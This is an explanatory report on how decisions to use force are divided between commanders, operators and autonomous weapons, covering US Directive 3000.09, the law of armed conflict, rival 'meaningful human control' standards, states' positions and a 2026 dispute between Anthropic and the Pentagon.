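# Command relationships between people and autonomous weapons: who decides when, where and how force is used

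## What an autonomous weapon is and what it means to command one

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used weapons with some autonomy since the Second World War, mostly to steer a torpedo or missile onto a target that a person had already picked, or to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Weapons that search for their own targets have been rarer. People still decide whether to use these weapons and for what purpose, and they normally set the area and the kind of target beforehand. A command relationship is the arrangement that divides such decisions among commanders, operators and the machine's programming.

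No single definition has international agreement. Scharre and Horowitz, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a UN special rapporteur used similar wordings, but that there was no standard one. Governments still disagreed eleven years later, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Most people argue from the American definitions in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first edition from 2012. These may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update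 was due in early September, so anyone applying the 2023 wording should first check for a newer edition.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence of actions involved in attacking a target. Soldiers call it the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. A person or machine has to detect an object, track it as it moves, identify it, select it for attack, rank it against other selected targets, time the shot, fire, and then assess what the shot did. A machine can do any one of these tasks while people do the rest.

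Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. Radar detects and tracks the aircraft, and a computer works out its likely identity and passes it to the pilot, who has no picture of the target. The pilot considers that identity along with the aircraft's altitude and speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the general situation, then decides whether to attack this aircraft or group of aircraft. That decision is target selection, and here a person makes it. The pilot also chooses how many missiles to launch, and when.

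After launch, the machine takes over again. Some missiles lock on to the target before they leave the aircraft. Others lock on only in flight and carry no data about the specific aircraft the pilot intends to hit. Such a missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever fits its parameters, and the pilot cannot recall it. It hits the intended aircraft because the pilot has followed tactics, techniques and procedures (the written methods for using a weapon) that leave only intended targets in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. A person or a sensor can then determine whether the missile hit.

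An air-defence system such as the American Patriot or the ship-based Aegis can divide the same steps differently between people and software. In automatic mode, the software also selects the targets, times the shots and fires, using criteria that people programmed in advance, while the operators watch.

This division of labour between people and weapons dates back to at least the Second World War. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo as the first mass-produced American weapon of this sort. It entered combat in May 1943, when an aircrew dropped one against a German U-boat. Hydrophones around its midsection picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered towards the sound. The crew had chosen the target, place and time of the attack, and the torpedo guided itself over the last stretch,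 where human aim would probably have missed.

### What activation separates

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. Its glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, can pick out targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator."

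A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups such as a particular tank formation, that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to impact, provided the operator decides what to attack. Fire-and-forget missiles are also semi-autonomous if crews use them as the fighter pilot does.

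An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level. It still counts as autonomous because it selects targets with no further human input. A reviewer told that a person supervises the weapon learns that someone may be able to stop it, but not who chose the target.

According to CNAS, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target and then activates the weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. A fairly simple test is whether anyone knows, at the moment of activation, which target the weapon will attack. A fighter pilot using a semi-autonomous weapon knows this. The crew that launches a Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies a search pattern over a wide area looking for enemy radars, knows only the class of target and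 the area. CNAS concludes that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk than semi-autonomous ones of hitting friendly forces or civilians, since no person has looked at the particular target and approved it.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "activated", which the 2023 glossary does not define. The sensible reading is the human act after which the weapon may carry out its programmed functions, including any selection of targets. This act need not coincide with a launch. An operator may activate an air-defence battery by switching it to automatic mode, with no missile in the air and perhaps no enemy in sight. Activation also differs from a seeker switching on in flight, which happens after the last human act. Anyone writing an order that gives a time for "activation" has to specify which event they mean.

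The wording is ambiguous in a second way. A weapon counts as autonomous if it *can* select targets, but as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. One weapon can fit both descriptions. Just Security describes drones that could run a whole engagement alone but that reportedly wait, by design and procedure, for an operator's approval. Such a drone's category depends on a setting and a rule, and either can change without any change to the airframe. The Department of Defense partly addresses this problem by treating a system with both modes as autonomous when senior officials decide whether to approve it.

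What counts as part of the "weapon system" also matters. Scharre and Horowitz include the launching platform, the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links along with the munition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that officials still picture a drone or a missile, while target selection is moving into the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to weapons. Its proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether that agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

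Suppose a bomb flies to a set of coordinates. If an operator chose the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If software chose it and passed the coordinates to the launcher with nobody in between, no person selected the target, even though the bomb is the same. The 2023 directive does not clearly settle whether the second case counts as an autonomous weapon, because it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

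### Three meanings of autonomy

When people disagree about how autonomous a weapon is, they are often measuring different things. Scharre and Horowitz separate three dimensions of autonomy that can vary independently.

- The human-machine command-and-control relationship. A machine may stop and wait for a person before it continues (human *in* the loop), run by itself while a person watches and can intervene (*on* the loop), or run with no possibility of intervention (*out of* the loop).
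- The complexity of the machine. This runs from "automatic" devices with a simple mechanical response, such as a trip wire, through "automated" systems that follow more elaborate rules, to machines that learn or direct themselves in ways that nobody could read directly from their code. The boundaries are vague, and engineers disagree about where a given system falls.
- The type of decision. A mine and a toaster are both simple devices that work with nobody in the loop once someone has set them. The difference in danger comes entirely from the task.

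A more sophisticated weapon is not necessarily a more autonomous one. A modern air-to-air missile is far more sophisticated than a mine, but a person chooses its target. Better image recognition in the missile's seeker might make it more likely to hit the intended aircraft, but the pilot would still select the target. A crude sensor attached to a warhead, however, can select targets on its own. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon accordingly does not mention artificial intelligence, and a law on "AI weapons" would cover a different set of weapons from a law on autonomous weapons.

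Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, also concluded that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, since no machine performs every military task and people still choose each machine's mission. It is more useful to ask which tasks a person does and which the machine does. Just Security still describes autonomy as one spectrum, measured by how much control the operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. That spectrum adequately describes the command-and-control relationship, but it doesn't cover the other two dimensions.

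The loop terms are confusing when people use them without naming a task. Scharre and Horowitz apply them to selecting and engaging specific targets. Used this way, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" roughly matches its category of operator-supervised ones. They counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems in service or in development. Nearly all of these systems were for shooting at missiles, rockets or aircraft, not people. The Harpy was the only weapon they found in operational use that searched for targets with people out of the loop, though that count is now more than a decade old.

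The match is only rough because the pilot is out of the loop once a fire-and-forget missile has left the aircraft. The pilot is "in the loop" only for target selection, and an order or contract that uses the phrase should specify "for target selection". US policy does not require this arrangement. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, states that this standard does not mean that a person is in the loop.

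### Command and control are different things

Command and control are different things, though soldiers use the two words together. Command is authority over a force and responsibility for what it does. Control is directing an action as it happens: steering, aiming, firing or calling it off.

In a drone strike in Ukraine, command and control belong to different people. CSIS describes a typical team, on either side of the war, as three to six people for one small attack drone. A pilot flies it, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage. The pilot controls the drone, while the commander is in command throughout without ever operating it.

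If software replaces the pilot and flies the drone to a target the commander has named, the machine controls the flight but the commander's position is unchanged. The software may also select the target, from a class the commander has approved and inside an area the commander has drawn. The commander then gives up control over selection too, but still authorises the attack, sets its limits and is responsible for it. Commanders have always delegated to subordinates in this way. But a weapon, unlike a subordinate, cannot understand the purpose of an order, question it or be punished for a bad choice, so the commander cannot pass responsibility to it along with the task.

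The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify and destroy a target without manual human control. The US Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises or directs the use of such a weapon, or operates it, to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These may be three different people, and only the operator needs to be near the controls.

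Critics doubt that a person who delegates this much is still in command. CNAS reports that some of them consider human control meaningful only if a person can intervene and shut the weapon down at any step. Their worry has substance, because a commander who activates a weapon with little idea of what it will attack has little more than formal authority. But the fighter pilot cannot intervene after launch either, and few people would call that attack uncontrolled. The pilot has good knowledge, at the moment of launch, of what the missile will do next. Commanders who hand over control likewise remain in command to the extent that they understand the weapon, have set its limits, and can expect it to stay within them.

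### When, where and how as separate questions

The Congressional Research Service describes human judgment in US policy as involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" a weapon will be employed. That list omits the choice of target, which an autonomous weapon makes at least in part by itself. Adding it gives five decisions: timing, place, target, means and purpose. How these are divided between person and weapon differs across three kinds of weapon that Scharre and Horowitz describe.

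| Question | Homing missile fired by a pilot | Air defence in automatic mode | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pilot picks the moment of launch | Operator starts the mode; software times each shot | Crew picks the launch; the munition's program sets the moment of attack |
| Place | Pilot picks the direction of fire | The ship or base under defence fixes it | Crew picks the search area; the munition finds the spot |
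| Target | Pilot picks the aircraft or group | People set the criteria; software picks each incoming object | Crew picks the class; the munition picks the radar |
| Means | Pilot picks the missile and the number | Commander picks the system and its mode | Crew picks the munition |
| Purpose | People | People | People |

Most of the questions have a general part and a particular part, and a person can settle the general part while the machine settles the rest. Timing is the clearest example. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, so the person who decides when it strikes does so well in advance, without a current view of the target. With a munition that waits over an area for a radar to switch on, the person sets only a period, and the exact minute depends as much on the enemy's behaviour as on the program.

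People decide the means and purpose in all three columns. An order that leaves "targeting" or "engagement" to the weapon does not yet specify which of the other three questions the weapon decides, or how much of each.

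## Establishing what law and policy require of the people in command

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is subject to both the law of armed conflict and national policy. The law of armed conflict covers every attack by any armed force, whatever the weapon. National policy differs from state to state, and ministers can revise it. The Geneva Conventions and their additional protocols contain no rules written for autonomous weapons and do not require a person to approve each target. Lawyers and governments therefore disagree about how older legal duties apply to a commander who will never see the final target, and about whether states should add a separate requirement of human control.

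### The legal duties in attack

The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China and Russia are parties to it. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that its forces must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working enemy tank qualifies almost anywhere, but a school qualifies only if, for example, troops are firing from it, and it stops qualifying once they leave.

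A commander who picks a target applies this test to one object, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon approves a description of targets. The commander needs good grounds for expecting that whatever matches the description, in that area and over that period, will be a lawful target. Radar emissions peculiar to one air-defence system make a fairly good description, while "adult carrying a long object" is a terrible one. Even a good description can fail to exclude soldiers whom the law protects because they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. For example, a tank still matches its description when its crew is climbing out with raised hands.

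Since a revision in July 2023, the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to turn that presumption into settings that determine how close a match the weapon needs before it attacks and what it does when the match is poor.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. There is no formula for the comparison because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

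A commander who knows the target in advance can check for civilians nearby, but one who doesn't has to consider the places where the weapon might find a match. Attacking a mobile radar may be acceptable in a desert but not beside a hospital. If the radar could plausibly be in either place within the search area, the plan has to be acceptable even if the radar is beside the hospital, or it has to prevent an attack there. The military advantage can also change over time. Destroying a radar an hour before an air raid is worth a great deal, but destroying it after the aircraft have gone home may be worth little.

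The people who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Most of the verification for an autonomous weapon has to happen before activation. Staff need to know what else in the area could match the target description, how old their intelligence is, and how the weapon behaved in tests in similar surroundings. The commander also needs a reason for using an autonomous weapon if a weapon aimed at a chosen target was available and would have done the same job at less risk to civilians.

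The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders already fire missiles that nobody can recall, and few lawyers think this alone makes them unlawful. But those missiles usually fly for minutes. A munition that searches for hours leaves far more time for circumstances to change, and if it has no radio link, nobody who learns of a change can call off the attack. The comparison with missiles therefore weakens as the search gets longer.

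Having a person decide to attack does not guarantee that the target is properly verified. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in the early days of the 2026 war in Iran. The school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If that account is right, another person reviewing the same record before approving the strike would probably not have caught the mistake.

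### Obligations on persons, not on weapons

The Law of War Manual holds that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, so the person using a weapon must use it lawfully. The law does not require the weapon itself to determine whether its target is a military objective, because an inanimate object cannot have an obligation.

A weapon that cannot tell a warship from a ferry could therefore still be lawful in waters where the commander has good reason to expect only warships. But a person charged with an unlawful attack cannot use the software's choice of target as a defense. The Manual adds that a person must refrain from using an autonomous weapon where the expected incidental harm would be excessive, and that the duty to take feasible precautions may matter more as autonomous functions become more sophisticated. Its examples of precautions are monitoring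 the weapon while it operates and building it to deactivate after a set time. Whether a commander is criminally liable when an attack goes wrong is a separate question that depends largely on what that commander knew or intended.

Most critics of autonomous weapons accept that the law binds people. They object that a commander who activates a weapon for a week over a whole province lacks the reasonably specific knowledge of the attack needed to make the judgments the law requires. This objection depends largely on what counts as one "attack". If the whole mission is one attack, a single judgment at activation covers every target the weapon later finds. If each engagement, or each small cluster of engagements in one place, is a separate attack, somebody needs to have made a judgment with that place and time in view. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary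 but does not specify how much activity makes up one attack. A legal adviser who clears a mission therefore has to take a view on this, even if nobody records it.

### The American standard

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Other parts of the directive address whether people exercise that judgment once the design allows it. The military services must certify that operators have been trained to do so. The senior officers who command US forces in each region must use a weapon consistently with its testing, its approval and its operators' training.

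The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that called it "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level could differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. Just Security points to a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that defended the vagueness as deliberate.

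The word "appropriate" is vague, but the requirements around it are more definite. Testing has to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A reviewer can check whether a weapon meets these requirements, and in practice a commander can probably learn more from them than from the word "appropriate".

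The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explained that the omission was intentional. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and so has an interest in the matter but is also unusually well placed to know what its drafters meant. In this account, appropriate human judgment means that someone makes an informed decision before force is used and is accountable for it. That decision need not come at the moment of each shot.

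Horowitz uses several weapons to show where people exercise judgment. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person could track and engage. A commander has already authorised its use to protect the ship, and the operator decides when to use automatic fire. Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with computer vision and that no one can overrule after launch. A commander still authorises force and an operator still fires the missile. Horowitz argues that the main difference from existing missiles is a more capable seeker.

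A harder example is an uncrewed combat aircraft with authority to find and shoot down enemy bombers in an active war zone. Horowitz names only one human judgment in this case, that of the commander who authorised the force and assigned the aircraft to the mission. Unlike in the other two cases, no operator picks the moment to attack. Horowitz considers this acceptable if testing has shown the software to be accurate against the relevant aircraft, and holds the commander responsible for the result. As a rule of thumb, the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier autonomy is to justify. An autonomous tank would need much more human oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet a far greater variety of targets and circumstances.

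Horowitz objects to terms such as "human in the loop" partly because they confuse two levels. At the operational level, a person always approves the mission and sends the forces. At the tactical level, existing guided weapons already complete attacks that nobody supervises to the end, so requiring a human in the loop there could rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Horowitz also expects US forces to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that had to wait for approval might be useless. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

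Horowitz is plainly right about what the directive requires. It is more doubtful that the standard secures much human judgment, because it sets no minimum. The wording gives a staff officer no basis for deciding that one commander's approval is enough for a three-hour search but not for a three-week one. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current edition an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons.

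Pentagon officials can misdescribe the policy. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant the operational loop, in which case the statement is true but doesn't mean that a person selects the targets. An officer drafting an order should work from the directive's text rather than press statements.

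### Meaningful human control

The rival standard, meaningful human control, entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal weapons reviews. Many states and campaigners have adopted the phrase, but they disagree about what it means nearly as much as Americans disagree about what "appropriate" means.

Horowitz and Scharre offered an undemanding version in a 2015 primer for CNAS. They began with how people control existing weapons and drew out three components:

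- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, to ensure effective control over its use.

None of this requires anyone to watch the weapon after launch. A fire-and-forget missile can meet the requirements, and so could the bomber-hunting aircraft if its commander knew enough.

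Roff and Moyes asked for more in a 2016 paper for Article 36: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment with the potential for timely intervention, and a framework of accountability. They applied these requirements to individual attacks, and warned against defining an attack so broadly that one human decision covers many separate uses of force. Whether a weapon's use meets their requirements therefore depends on its area and duration, which is not true of the American wording.

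In 2020, Amoroso and Tamburrini tied human control to three roles for a person: to act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, to bear responsibility, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force against people. They proposed a graded scheme based on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's levels of control, which range from a person choosing the target, through a person approving the machine's choice or holding a veto, to no human involvement. The stronger levels would apply by default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. The obvious candidate for an exception is defence against incoming munitions, with a person holding a veto.

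In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which forces could use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

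### Where the standards disagree

Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. This is a good objection to any version that requires control until impact. It has little force against the version in the 2015 primer Horowitz co-wrote, which existing weapons can satisfy. The practical disagreement is between the American standard and the stricter versions.

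The table applies three positions to four weapons. Most entries are inferences from the published criteria.

| Weapon | US standard | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles | Acceptable | Acceptable as an agreed exception, with a human veto | Acceptable within limits and under supervision |
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Acceptable | Acceptable, since a person chose the target | Largely outside the proposed rules |
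| Munition searching for radars with no radio link | Acceptable if tested, reviewed and approved | Unacceptable without an agreed exception, since nobody chooses, approves or can veto the target | Doubtful: a suitable type of target, but no supervision |
| Drone searching for individual soldiers | Not prohibited, though hard to show that it can work lawfully | Unacceptable unless a person chooses or approves the target | Prohibited |

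The answers agree where a person chose the target or where a defensive weapon fires at objects while a crew supervises it. They differ once the weapon searches for targets where no one can intervene, which is also where armed forces expect autonomy to help them most. On attacks against people, they disagree in principle. Horowitz sees a technical difficulty that better technology could overcome, since recognising a ship is much easier than judging whether a particular person is a combatant. The Red Cross would keep its ban however good the technology became.

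An attack that starts as semi-autonomous can become hard to classify while the weapon is in flight. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter into the woods for cover before the swarm arrives. The attack is semi-autonomous because the commander chose a specific target group, but American definitions do not settle whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks once the group has broken up. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would probably require a new human decision. Under either standard, the commander has the same legal problem, because the swarm may find other armoured vehicles in the same woods that nobody has verified.

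### American rules in December 2026

CSIS notes that the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 put Directive 3000.09 on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the first update passed in early September. As of early December there was no public confirmation of a new edition, so the January 2023 edition remains the latest known and any changes in the update are unknown.

The memorandum gives some indication of where policy is heading. It tells the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this requirement is closer to meaningful human control than the directive's present wording, and it would be hard to show that a missile that cannot be recalled meets it. The words "as needed" leave the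 Pentagon considerable discretion. The White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the applicable rules may be secret.

Legislators can learn whether the rules have changed, and how they are being applied, from notices and reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, one law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and giving reasons. Another requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A third requires notice whenever the Pentagon waives the senior review, in which top officials approve certain autonomous weapons.

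In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Outsiders also find existing practice hard to assess. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

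On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which would put parts of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of target-selection data and logic. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

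These terms would move American law noticeably towards control. Horowitz's future missile, which the directive permits, could fail a requirement that every covered weapon have a means of intervention. But the same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and NOTUS found that it did not specify what human judgment would look like. The committee assigned verification to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Horowitz was not very worried about the directive's revision, but he told NOTUS that passing a law to make human decisions central to the use of force was "where Congress could make a difference".

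The draft, listed as S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, then went into negotiation with the House. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December, as *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported. Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions at that stage, so the June draft is not safe to cite as law. The text to check is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which had not yet been enacted when the committee released it.

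### Geneva and the positions of other states

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states can hold up the rest. The UN did not get the binding treaty it had hoped for by 2026, but on 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The decision changes nothing for commanders today, but anyone buying a weapon meant to serve for 20 years should allow for new rules on targets or supervision.

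Britain's position resembles the American one. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that people could provide it by setting a weapon's parameters in advance. The ministry's newer wording, from a November 2024 publication, is "appropriate human oversight", according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. "Oversight" suggests that someone watches while the weapon operates, whereas the "judgment" in the American policy can end at launch. A combined headquarters with British and American staff should find out whether its members consider that difference important before they share an autonomous weapon.

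China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Hardly any weapon under development would have all five features. China treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, the requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than American policy, because it excludes munitions with no radio link.

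Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and has resisted binding rules. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Its forces have deployed the V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. Just Security says it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut its radio link. Russia's position would allow it to count programming such a weapon before launch as sufficient control.

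### A supplier's conditions: Anthropic and the Pentagon

At least one company, as well as states, has tried to set a standard of human involvement. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over uses of its model, Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk after it refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pentagon policy was that suppliers should accept "any lawful use".

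June's memorandum made the government's position in the dispute a general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agency heads can grant limited exceptions of up to a year.

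The government has a strong argument against letting a company switch off a weapon in wartime. Commanders answer for attacks under the law of armed conflict and suppliers generally do not, so the company would have power over operations without matching responsibility. This argument does not cover a company that refuses in advance to sell for a given purpose, which leaves the chain of command intact and the government without a product. The government may even learn something from the refusal, since the developer often knows better than the buyer where a model fails. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit on autonomy, because the law does not explicitly require human control.

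A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would have covered less than the public argument suggested. NOTUS reports that systems such as Claude can help troops identify likely targets, and that forces used them this way in the war in Iran. If a person decides whether to attack, such a system is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, however much it influenced the decision. A company that wants to keep its model out of target selection therefore has to name that use in the contract, and a commander who receives the system has to read the terms before assuming that the supplier has ruled anything out.

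## Dividing the decisions between people and the machine

Whoever sets up a command relationship has to decide which steps a person carries out and which the machine does. People argue about who selects the target, who approves the attack and who can still call it off. Few object to software that steers a drone or tracks a vehicle.

### The five levels

The table below compares the options on a five-level scale. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Sharkey adapted the scale from research on how people interact with machines. The table uses the version from Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), which changes levels 4 and 5. The table's last column gives the nearest American category, inferred from the definitions in Directive 3000.09.

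| Level | Who selects | Who approves | Who can abort | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | The same person, by starting the attack | Not specified | Semi-autonomous |
| 2 | A person, from targets a program suggests | The same person, by choosing | Not specified | Semi-autonomous |
| 3 | A program | A person, before the attack | Not specified once the person has approved | Semi-autonomous, if the operator really decides |
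| 4 | A program | Nobody, for the individual target | A supervising person | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 5 | A program, from goals people set at planning or activation | Nobody, for the individual target | Nobody | Autonomous |

The American category "semi-autonomous" covers levels 1 to 3 because an operator makes the final choice of target in all three. A reviewer who reads the term on a data sheet therefore can't tell whether the operator found the target or pressed a button to approve the only one on the screen.

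At levels 1 to 3, the scale does not specify whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch. A pilot who fires a missile that nobody can recall is at level 1. The crew of an automatic gun with a working off switch is at level 4, with less control than the pilot over target selection but more power to stop the attack. Orders therefore have to cover target selection and the power to abort separately.

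The scale also omits how much ground and time one decision covers and how well informed it is. An operator who gets four seconds to approve a coloured box is at level 3, which ranks as stricter than level 4 even if the level 4 crew has been watching the same airspace all night.

### Choosing a level

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the default is level 1 or 2, and each agreed exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, the type of target, the place, and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets the level of human control.

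They would allow level 3 for planned attacks on objectives whose existence and position are already known. People chose those targets during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also allow it against people or crewed vehicles in places such as the high seas or a desert, if no civilians are present. Someone must still check whether the people under attack are surrendering or wounded before approving each attack. Level 4 might be enough for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS do. They would never allow level 5. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour all count in favour of more human control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

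No treaty contains these rules, but they make a usable checklist. In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the strict default partly as a precaution, because the behaviour of autonomous weapons is so uncertain. That reason weakens as test results accumulate, at least for a particular weapon in a particular setting.

Other writers start from a single factor. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, starts from the mission and considers three types: attacking critical targets, protection and denying terrain. The mission is a sensible starting point, but it isn't enough to determine how to divide decisions between people and the machine. Protecting a ship in open water and protecting a checkpoint in a town are both protection missions, but the people nearby are very different.

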